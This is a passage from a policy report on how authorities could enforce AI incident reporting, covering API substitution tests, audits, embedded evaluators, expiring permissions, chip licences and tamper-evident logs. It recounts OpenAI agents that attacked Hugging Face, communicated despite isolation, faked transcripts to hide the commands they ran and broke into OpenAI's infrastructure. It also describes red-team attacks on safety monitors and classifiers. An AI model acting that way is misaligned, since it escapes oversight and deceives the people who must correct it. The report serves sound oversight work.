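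A dishonest company could also replace the model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses this tactic and others, such as behaving correctly only on known benchmarks. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that the company cannot recognise the tests and send only those to the right model.

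*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses partial replacement. The tester runs the claimed model over each answer from the service and measures how unlikely that model was to produce those words. An honest company may use unusual settings, which tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first adjusts for a common shift. It then counts the answers that still score as very unlikely. With 200 requests, of which a substitute model answered about 10%, it caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions. Two older tests, including Gao and colleagues', caught no substitutions in the comparison when they had to tolerate the same range of honest settings.

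In one setting, the new method never detected a 10% substitution by an older version of the same model, even with 400 requests. It also requires the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most leading commercial models unless the developer provides them.

For closed models, a tester must use answers from the developer's official service as the reference. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses a similar approach to test intermediaries that resell access to models including Claude and GPT. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers and cautions that a pass does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the prompts it uses. These comparisons can expose a dishonest reseller, but they cannot show whether the official service matches the model the developer described to an authority.

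An authority could partly solve this problem by collecting a model's answers to test questions on the day of its release and repeating the test every week. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a new risk summary when it deploys a substantially modified version of a frontier model. If the answers changed sharply and no summary appeared, the authority would have a reason to ask why. But the most sensitive tests pick up even a single step of further training or a switch to new hardware. The developer also describes in its own safety framework how it decides which changes are substantial enough to disclose, so it could leave many detected changes unreported without breaking any rule.

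### Why testing does not reveal incidents

All these tests examine how a model answers now, which an incident may not change. If an agent opens the wrong valve on 20 May and workers are injured, the same model will give the same pattern of answers on 21 May. The test would correctly find no difference, and the authority would still not know about the injuries. If the developer later retrained the model to prevent another accident, the test might detect the change, but it would look like a routine update. One provider told Chauvin and colleagues that it makes changes regularly.

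Outsiders also cannot query a model that has no public interface. A developer may use an unreleased model for months to write code or run experiments. OpenAI has said that such a model was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

### Which kinds of silence become visible

Nobody has measured how often these sources uncover what a developer has not reported, so the last column of the table is a rough judgement. It leaves out confidential periodic reports, because the authority can see for itself when one is missing.

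| What the developer has not reported | Who is most likely to notice | How soon | Chance that someone notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document it had to publish | Anyone who checks its website | Days | Very high |
| A large change to a public model | Researchers who run statistical tests | Hours to weeks | High, if they have a good reference |
| A break-in or serious injury at another organisation | The victim, researchers or employees | Days to months | Better than even |
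| Small harms spread across many users | Deployers, or volunteers who compile databases | Months or years | Low |
| A near miss or an incident confined to the developer's own systems | Employees | Unpredictable | Very low |

These differences could affect a developer's decision to report. Suppose that after a break-in at another company, there is a 50% chance that the victim exposes the developer's role, a 20% chance that a researcher or journalist does, and a 10% chance that an employee does. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9), or 64%. For an incident inside the developer's own network, only an employee could expose it in this example, so the chance is 10%.

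The developer in the earlier example would lose $50 million by reporting an incident. If the break-in has a 64% chance of being discovered, the maximum EU fine is enough to make the developer report it, even if the Commission has only a 50% chance of proving the reporting breach. If the internal incident has a 10% chance of being discovered, the developer would report it only if it expected the Commission to prove the reporting breach and impose the maximum fine. Under California's $1 million penalty, the developer would gain by concealing both incidents.

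## Can auditors inside the company replace its own reports?

An auditor with access to a developer's records could find the near misses and internal break-ins that outsiders rarely see. In 2026, outside assessors checked Anthropic's risk reports against confidential evidence and reconstructed much of the attack on Hugging Face. The developers had agreed to this work and had a large say in who came in, how long they stayed and what they could see. Such an auditor can test the reports a company makes, but a company that has decided to stop reporting can also stop the audit unless the law gives the auditor a right to be there.

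### Four kinds of audit

The word "audit" covers four different jobs, which need different access.

| Job | Access the assessor needs | What the developer could still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that the developer follows its own framework | Unredacted risk reports, records of release decisions, private interviews with staff | Decisions that nobody wrote down, and staff who know about them |
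| Repeating its capability tests | The model, enough time and computing power | Unreleased models, or versions without safeguards |
| Testing its safeguards | The monitoring systems and permission to attack them | Systems outside the agreed test |
| Investigating an incident | Complete logs, training records, the engineers involved | Logs from other dates, and other incidents |

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, comes closest to checking a developer against its own framework in its work on risk reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compares the published report with a private version and other confidential data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning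 threshold. An authority with only the public report would have had much less evidence for that judgment.

For a review of the previous report, Anthropic gave METR five passages it had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Anthropic had written most of this material itself. A reviewer can spot a contradiction in such material but would struggle to notice an incident left out of it.

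Capability tests require less access. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 through a programming interface, on five tasks over ten business days, and was not paid. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR said it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

A developer might also prepare its model for test questions it has seen. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a way to run tests without showing the developer the questions. Google DeepMind researchers expect this to matter most for cybersecurity and government evaluations. Even a secret test has limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the settings tested (*This is how evaluators test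 if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

Tests of safeguards are more relevant to incident reports, because a developer whose monitors miss an escape may never discover that it has something to report. METR's *Updates* lists two such tests in 2026. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, and employees of METR and Redwood later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recounts that government testers in Britain and the United States received non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and also found ways around them.

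An investigation after an incident needs the most access. METR proposed in July that investigators ask what safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. The first investigation initially had two days. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full one could take weeks or months.

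### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI reached an agreement with the investigators on 29 July, eight days after it told the public that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two of whom work for METR and one for Redwood, describe what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

The agreement set seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI asked for the question on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour, and chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, its planned fixes, the quality of its own investigation, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure.

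These exclusions matter for enforcement because a reporting deadline depends on the date OpenAI's staff first knew of the attack, and none of the seven questions covered that date.

The investigators worked from two sets of records. The first came from the storage of a tool that OpenAI provided for downloading software, where the agents had left messages for one another. OpenAI handed over about 1.2 million entries from this storage, which the investigators pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. The second set consisted of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

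OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. That method favours agents that took part in the intrusion and could miss others that helped to plan it or refused to join. The investigators pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the third visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, found by searching for any agent that used the main message board. Allowing for overlap, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts in total.

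They then tested whether the second set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity from 7 to 13 July.

An authority could copy this test. To avoid detection, a company that removed one agent's transcript would also have to remove that agent's messages, and probably the replies to them. But both sets of records came from OpenAI, so the test would not detect an incident that a company had deleted entirely from both.

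### What the investigators added

According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), OpenAI's first account described a single system that strayed while pursuing the goal of its test. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' actions seemed aimed more at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked than at stealing the answers.

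The investigators also found that agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and had done so in at least 96 transcripts. All the fakes the investigators found were small experiments. Still, a company could hand over its logs in good faith and mislead an authority if its agents had altered them.

It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI would have published without outsiders, because its own report appeared on the same day and drew partly on the investigation. The investigators did not see that report in advance, and checking its claims was not part of their assignment.

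The investigators acknowledged that they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. They had far too much text to read in six days, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it, and the agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the attackers, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

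Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls the result "not exactly a complete study". That is a fair description of the analysis but a less fair one of the records, which were nearly complete for the agreed dates and message board.

OpenAI allowed the public report to include only 30 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, while a private report to the company contained more than 100. A regulator could ask for the private report. California's attorney general, who is already suing OpenAI, could demand it as evidence, and a confidentiality clause would not normally override a court order.

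### The evaluators promised in September

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with standing access inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence".

As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The table shows the arrangements that were public by the end of November.

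| Developer | Assessor | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with access similar to Anthropic's own risk teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can redact but not veto. |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | One chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope. Anthropic must approve publication. |
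| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Anthropic pays. The parties were still working out access and reporting in October. |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months. OpenAI selects the staff they speak to. |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed. A second assessment awaits agreement. |
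| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks. No public results on models used only inside the company. |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models in training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication. |

Most of the Anthropic terms, the more generous of the two sets, come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first report under the new access, shows how they work in practice. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and list what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what METR thinks and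 know that they cannot check it, though a regulator that received the full version could.

OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI has linked the programme to the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The programme may well satisfy the accord, which calls for independent evaluation without specifying how to do it.

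In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check is the first of the four jobs, and the one an authority would most need if OpenAI stopped reporting.

Apollo's terms also limit what it can do with a tip. If an engineer tells Apollo that agents escaped last month and nobody reported it, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may announce that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, but readers would not learn about the escape.

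### Can a developer simply shut the auditor out?

The main objection to relying on these auditors is that the developer gives them access, and sometimes pays them, so it can remove them as easily as it can stop sending reports.

Payment is less of a problem for METR than for Faculty. METR takes no fee from developers for its independent assessments, although it used about $400,000 of free computing credits at OpenAI. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Anthropic funds Faculty's work directly and already runs a joint business group with Faculty's parent company, Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

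Needing the developer's permission to investigate affects even an unpaid auditor. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged knowing that their report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced their judgment in drafting, editing and redacting it. They stood by their conclusions, but an investigator who worries about future invitations has some reason to be lenient.

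A developer can also discourage its staff from talking. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

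The objection is weaker if the company expels the auditors outright. If Anthropic cancelled the passes of METR's six employees, METR would know that day and would probably tell the public, so their removal would be about as visible as a missed periodic report.

A developer with something to hide would do better to keep the auditor but limit what it can examine. The developer could withhold one set of logs as trade secrets or leave one engineer off the interview list. It could also let an agreement expire. Apollo's engagement lasts four months and Transluce's first one lasts six weeks, so OpenAI could end their access by not renewing them.

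An auditor's benefit also depends on whether it can report its findings to the authority. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an employee exposes an internal incident. An auditor is on site for four months of the year and would notice 60% of the incidents during its stay. If incidents are equally likely in every month, the auditor has a 20% chance of noticing any given incident. If it can tell the authority, the chance that the authority learns of the incident is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%. If its contract keeps the finding confidential, the chance stays at 10%.

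That difference could change the developer's decision. In the earlier example of a $50 million incident, the developer could no longer expect to save money by staying silent once the chance of discovery reached 14%, even if the Commission had only a 50% chance of proving a breach.

### Putting the auditor beyond the developer's control

One reply to this objection is to let the authority appoint the auditor. In the Gujarat trial, auditors became far more honest once plants could neither choose nor pay them. But AI has only a handful of qualified evaluators, too few for random assignment to be meaningful. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but leave the authority with even fewer people to appoint, so it might need to train its own.

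The auditor also needs a legal right of access, because appointing one is of little use if the developer can refuse access. Perez proposes enforceable access to evidence for both supervising authorities and independent evaluators. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, on the forum LessWrong, wants the law to require that, after a severe enough incident, investigators get access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes.

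The EU already has versions of both powers through the AI Office's model evaluations. But finding an incident that a company didn't report requires searching its logs and messages, so the Office should request those as well as the model.

American states have begun to legislate on audits. Illinois will require annual audits under SB 315, California's 2026 measures cover verification (SB 813) and the registration of auditors (AB 1405), and Connecticut has a pilot. A clear advantage of annual audits is that the state can tell when one is missing. A register can identify auditors and perhaps exclude bad ones, but registered auditors still need a right to see the logs.

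That right should also cover preserving records. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that held their messages, but OpenAI did not copy the messages until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out. An auditor who had received automatic copies from the start would have known.

The easiest reform would be to require the auditor to tell the authority when a developer refuses access. Every quarter, the auditor could file a signed list of what it had requested and what the developer had refused, delayed or redacted, even if there was nothing to list. The developer could not block the filing by contract, and the authority would notice a missing list the morning after it was due. METR already publishes statements about redactions voluntarily, so the work is feasible.

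The duty would not help with records that the auditor never thought to request, and an auditor hoping for another contract might request less, so it would work best with an auditor appointed by the authority. Even without one, the duty would have helped in the summer of 2026. OpenAI told the investigators in early August that it had used keywords to select the first transcripts. An authority would have learned this at the next filing, or about three weeks before the public did if the law required immediate notice of serious gaps.

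## Can permission be made to end when the reports stop?

Under automatic expiry, permission ends on a set date unless someone renews it, so when a report is missing, the developer must act to keep its model on the market. With a fine, or a suspension like Cruise's, the authority must act first.

Expiry works best with periodic reports, because an authority can't tie an expiry date to an incident report that it doesn't know is due. It could make renewal depend on a periodic report that lists all incidents, but a developer could still renew its permission by submitting a false list.

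### Medicines that need renewal every year

The EU can approve a medicine for a serious disease before the company has finished the usual trials. This conditional authorisation lasts one year. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006) sets out how a company renews it:

1. At least six months before the expiry date, the company applies for renewal and sends an interim report on the studies it still owes.
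2. A committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reassesses the medicine's benefits and risks and gives its opinion within 90 days.
3. The Commission decides whether to renew.

If the company applies on time, the authorisation stays valid until the Commission decides, however long that takes. The aim is to remove medicines from the market only for public health reasons. A company that never applies loses its authorisation at the end of the year, but one that files a disappointing report can keep selling while officials consider it.

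Refusing to renew an authorisation can take a long time. Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, kept its authorisation for 18 months after EMA's committee first recommended against renewal in September 2023. The maker appealed, and the committee confirmed its opinion in January 2024. In May 2024, the Commission asked the committee to look again, partly because of additional data from patients, according to EMA (2024). The committee gave the same answer in June 2024, October 2024 and March 2025, according to Muscular Dystrophy UK. The Commission refused renewal on 28 March 2025 because the evidence had not confirmed that the drug worked, according to EMA's *Translarna*.

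Some patients could keep taking the drug even then. According to the maker's statement in Pipeline Review (2025), individual countries can allow continued use under two articles of EU medicines law. One covers patients already taking a withdrawn drug, and the other lets a doctor order an unauthorised medicine for a particular patient.

The EU had granted 89 conditional authorisations for medicines by the end of 2023, according to *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines*. It rarely takes them away. None of the 30 medicines approved this way between 2006 and 2016 had its authorisation revoked or suspended in that period, according to PharmTech's *Conditional Marketing Authorization Has Positive Impact in Europe*. Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026) followed 26 cancer medicines in *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*.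 By 31 March 2025, ten had received a standard authorisation and 14 were still conditional. One company had withdrawn its medicine, and another medicine had lost its authorisation after the EMA's committee recommended against renewal.

For four of the 14 medicines that were still conditional, the last listed deadline for the required studies had already passed. For the breast cancer drug trastuzumab deruxtecan, it had passed more than three years earlier, the longest gap of the four. A conditional authorisation can therefore outlast the original deadline for its evidence. The companies may not have been late, because EMA's committee can change the deadlines at each renewal and may still have been assessing results. A legislature that copied this model for AI would have to specify whether permission depends on applying for renewal or on delivering the promised information.

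### Companies that stop filing accounts

Public companies in the United States must file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A company that can't file on time must say so and explain why within one business day after the deadline. It then gets 15 more days for an annual report or five for a quarterly one.

A company that files reports late with the SEC generally loses access to a short form for registering new share sales until it has filed on time for 12 months. This makes raising money slower, and it happens automatically, without the SEC having to open a case.

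The SEC must issue an order to impose the heavier sanctions. It can suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days without a hearing. It can also revoke the shares' registration, which bars brokers from trading them, but only after giving the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could not keep renewing a ten-day suspension on the same grounds, as it had done for more than a year with one company's shares.

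The SEC uses these powers far more often than the EU refuses to renew a medicine. Its annual enforcement results list 121 proceedings in fiscal year 2023 and 59 in fiscal year 2024 against companies with overdue filings. On one day in May 2012, it suspended trading in 379 dormant companies. But few people depend on a dormant company, so these figures are weak evidence of whether an authority would act as readily against the developer of a widely used model.

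### Chips that need a renewed licence

Engineers have proposed building expiry into the chips that run AI models. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe three components: a digital licence for a set amount of computing, a meter that tracks how much the chip has used, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design:

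1. A small circuit on the chip generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, usually through the chip's owner.
2. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to a stored allowance.
4. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. At zero, the circuit blocks a function that the chip needs.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The allowance also returns to zero when the chip loses power, so the owner gains nothing by restarting the chip. The authority never has to send an "off" signal, which an owner could block by disconnecting the chip. Petrie would put thousands of these circuits on each chip, so an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic beside them. He estimates 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia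 H100, a common AI chip.

The design does not specify who should get a licence or why. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that renewal could depend on chips reporting their activity. An authority could also refuse to sign a licence until it had received the developer's quarterly summary.

Nobody has publicly demonstrated a working chip of this kind. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates hardware off-switches as plausible but still in need of research. He cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to reach enough chips. The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy a licence to unlock certain chip features. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the possibility of adding licences to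 existing AI chips through a software update, which would be faster but probably easier to defeat.

The US Congress is considering a more modest requirement. The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track where advanced chips are, but would not allow anyone to disable them. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, plans to propose next year that each advanced chip be required to verify an operating licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

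Chip licences are a clumsy way to enforce one developer's reporting duty. A cloud company's chips may serve hundreds of customers, and refusing to license them would affect every customer. The cloud company can instead suspend only that developer's account, a measure Ansari rates as deployable today. This would work against a developer that rents its computers, but not against one that owns its data centres.

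### Signed statements about which model is running

Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement from hardware about what software it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software is genuine. It can then sign a "fingerprint" of the program it has loaded, a short code calculated from the program's contents. If anyone changes the program, the fingerprint changes. An authority that recorded a model's fingerprint at release could request a new signed statement each week and check whether the fingerprint still matches.

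Parts of this system are already on sale. Nvidia's H100 can attest to its own software, mainly so that cloud customers can trust machines they do not own. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that engineers have demonstrated location checks using the chip's ability to prove its identity. Attestation of a whole frontier model for a regulator is still a proposal. Ansari found that, as of April 2026, the available systems did not support work spread across several AI chips, which the largest models require. Researchers have repeatedly found security flaws in an older Intel system built for similar purposes.

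Researchers who test a closed model from outside have no trusted copy to compare it with, and attestation would solve that one problem. But a valid signature shows only that the named software ran on a genuine chip, not that a report about the software's effects is true. In the invented factory accident, the approved model opened the wrong valve, so its attestation for that day would have been valid. The developer could also run a different model on undisclosed machines.

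### Logs that go straight to the authority

A developer could also send the authority a fingerprint of its activity log every evening, so that it could not quietly rewrite the log after an accident. Its computers would calculate each fingerprint from that day's log and the previous day's fingerprint. If someone later deleted the valve command from the log for 20 May, the recalculated fingerprints for that day and every later day would not match the authority's copies.

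The authority could make this check without reading customers' conversations. It would hold only the fingerprints and could demand the full logs after an accident. It would also notice the next morning if a fingerprint had not arrived.

Web browsers already use tamper-evident logs in this way. Since 2018, Google's Chrome has rejected new website security certificates unless they come with proof that they were entered in public logs. The check is automatic, so no one has to investigate the website. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires a comparable feed from AI developers.

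Fingerprints prove that nobody has changed a log since the developer sent the fingerprints, but not that the log was complete or accurate. OpenAI's agents, for example, had learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. The authority would also need a way to search the logs it obtained. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) tested a method in which a language model labels the events in a log and a separate program checks their order against exact rules. The method found violations better than language models working alone, even when a small model did the labelling. The authority could use it to look for injuries that engineers had recorded but the developer had not reported.

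### A graduated rule for a widely used model

Neither the EU nor California issues a permission for general-purpose models that could expire, so a legislature would first have to create one. It could then avoid a sudden shutdown by removing the permission in steps. Suppose that a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue fails to file the quarterly summary due on 15 July. The law could set these dates in advance:

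| Date | What happens if the summary is still missing |
|---|---|
| 16 July | The authority's system sends a reminder. The developer can get one 15-day extension by signing an explanation, which moves the later dates back by 15 days. |
| 14 August | The developer may not accept new customers. |
| 14 September | The developer must limit total use of the model to 90% of its July level. Essential users keep their full service. |
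| 15 October | The developer must withdraw the model from everyone except essential users. |
| 15 April | The exception for essential users ends, unless the authority extends it for a user with no safe alternative. |

Hospitals, emergency services and utilities would register as essential users before a developer missed any deadline, and show how they would switch to another model. After 15 October, their fees could go into an account that the developer could not draw on until it filed its report. Otherwise, a developer with many hospital customers would lose less by not reporting.

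The early steps could be enough to make this developer file. If revenue fell in proportion to use, the 10% limit would cost it about $5.5 million a day. In the earlier example of a developer hiding a $50 million incident, a $45 million penalty was enough to make it file when the chance of discovery was 10%. The limit would cost more than that by its ninth day, 22 September, more than three weeks before the general withdrawal.

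A developer could keep its permission from expiring by filing a false summary, so the law would still need a separate penalty for false statements. The authority should also be able to reject a summary with blank sections, so that the original expiry dates still apply.

### Dependent users and wrongful shutdowns

An abrupt stop can do more harm than the missing report. Perez compares AI systems with chemical plants, where operators follow a set shutdown sequence because an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent. The steps in the table serve the same purpose, but they would not protect a small business that had built its product on the model and did not count as essential. It would have three months from the missed deadline to find a replacement, if the authority published both the deadline and the failure to meet it.

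An authority could also stop a model for a bad reason. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known. After training a new filter to block the method, it restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

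A rule based on reports would give officials and judges much less to argue about, because they would only need to check whether a complete document had arrived. But such a simple test could stop a safe model just because its developer was disorganised. Automatic receipts, the extension and the month between steps would give the developer time to correct a clerical error or go to court.

Perez's evidence suggests that harmful systems usually keep running. Two language models classified about 1,400 incidents for him, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, he found no sign that the system was stopped. But the incidents came from a database of AI harms, which would probably leave out wrongful shutdowns of harmless systems, so his figures cannot show whether leaving a harmful system running is more common than shutting down a harmless one.

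He also found that only seven of 40 AI governance instruments contain binding requirements on stopping, and that none fully explains when operation may resume. A rule based on reports could set a simple condition for resuming, such as filing every overdue report and handing over the logs for the missing period.

### Governments and attackers

A government that controls renewals could use them to punish a company or pressure another country. Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones. A legislature could limit the danger by requiring the authority to renew whenever a report is complete. For chips, Petrie suggests dividing the signing power among several parties. If any three of five keyholders could renew a licence, three would have to refuse before the chips stopped, whereas requiring all five signatures would let any one keyholder shut the chips down.

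Dividing the keys would also make them harder to steal. A thief with enough keys could issue unlimited licences, while an attacker who destroyed every copy could disable the chips permanently. A broken connection could also stop the chips, so Petrie proposes licences that last for days. Longer licences keep chips running through longer outages but delay a justified stop. With a seven-day licence, a developer could continue for up to a week after the authority refused to renew it. Automatic stops can also fail, and Perez warns that a capable AI agent might act against one.

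### Regulators who always renew

The record of conditionally approved medicines suggests that an authority may renew permission almost every time. Companies may simply be meeting the conditions, since expecting a yearly review gives them good reason to produce acceptable evidence. But the drug Translarna shows how hard it can be to remove a product once patients depend on it, and an AI authority would face similar pressure from a popular model's users.

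Automatic expiry helps most when the developer files nothing, because officials then have no report to approve. They might still grant repeated extensions, so the law could allow only one and require the authority to publish its reasons for granting it. The law could not stop the legislature from changing the dates, as the EU did in July 2026 when it postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

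## What can be enforced when the developer is gone, abroad or no longer in control?

Fines, audits and expiring permissions put pressure on a developer that still runs its model and wants to keep selling it. They work less well if the developer has published the weights, gone bankrupt, dropped the product, or ignored the authority's letters from abroad. The authority may then have to turn to others, such as a website that hosts the model, a company that bought it or a business that uses it.

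### When the weights are open

A developer cannot take back weights it has published. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that anyone can copy and redistribute the files indefinitely, and can remove the built-in safeguards by training the model further at little cost.

The developer may still owe documents. EU law exempts developers of free and open-source models from having to keep technical documentation for authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model and, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there. To qualify, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information, and must not charge for the model. The exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk, whose developers must still report serious incidents. Even an exempt developer must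 publish a summary of its training data and, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, cooperate with the authorities.

The duty to report incidents therefore still applies after a model's weights are published, but the developer can report only the incidents it hears about. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU Code of Practice acknowledges this difficulty and places more emphasis on safeguards before release and on warnings to users. In California, publishing the weights probably also removes one of the four kinds of reportable event, because nobody needs authorisation to access public weights.

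A recall is unenforceable in practice. The European Commission can request one only from the model's provider, which could delete its own download page but not the copies on other people's machines. The table shows whom else an authority in the EU could approach.

| Who | What they could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting site | Remove the files | A missing report may not make the files illegal |
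| Cloud company | Close the account of a customer running a dangerous copy | The AI Act's powers over models are directed at providers, so help may be voluntary |
| Company that modifies the model | Report as the provider of the modified model | Applies only to very large modifications |
| Deployer | Supply logs, report incidents and suspend use | Duties cover only high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest |

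Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act leaves in place the liability rules for hosting sites in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under those rules, a site is not liable for illegal files that users upload as long as it removes them promptly once it learns of them. A site could reasonably doubt that a model becomes illegal because its developer missed a report. The authority would have a stronger argument if the Commission had already requested the model's withdrawal. But removing the files from one popular site would mainly slow down new users.

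The AI Act does not specify who is responsible for a general-purpose model after someone modifies it, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company cannot find out the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A company that crosses the threshold with such a model takes on all the duties for systemic risk, including incident reports.

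Few companies will cross the threshold for becoming the provider. Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and another company removes its safeguards with 3 × 10<sup>21</sup>. The second company has used 0.01% of the original computing, and would have to use more than 3,000 times that amount to become the provider. Computing is a poor measure of responsibility because a modification that takes little of it can make a model much more dangerous. The company that altered the model doesn't have to report under the rules for models, and the developer, which does, cannot see the altered copy.

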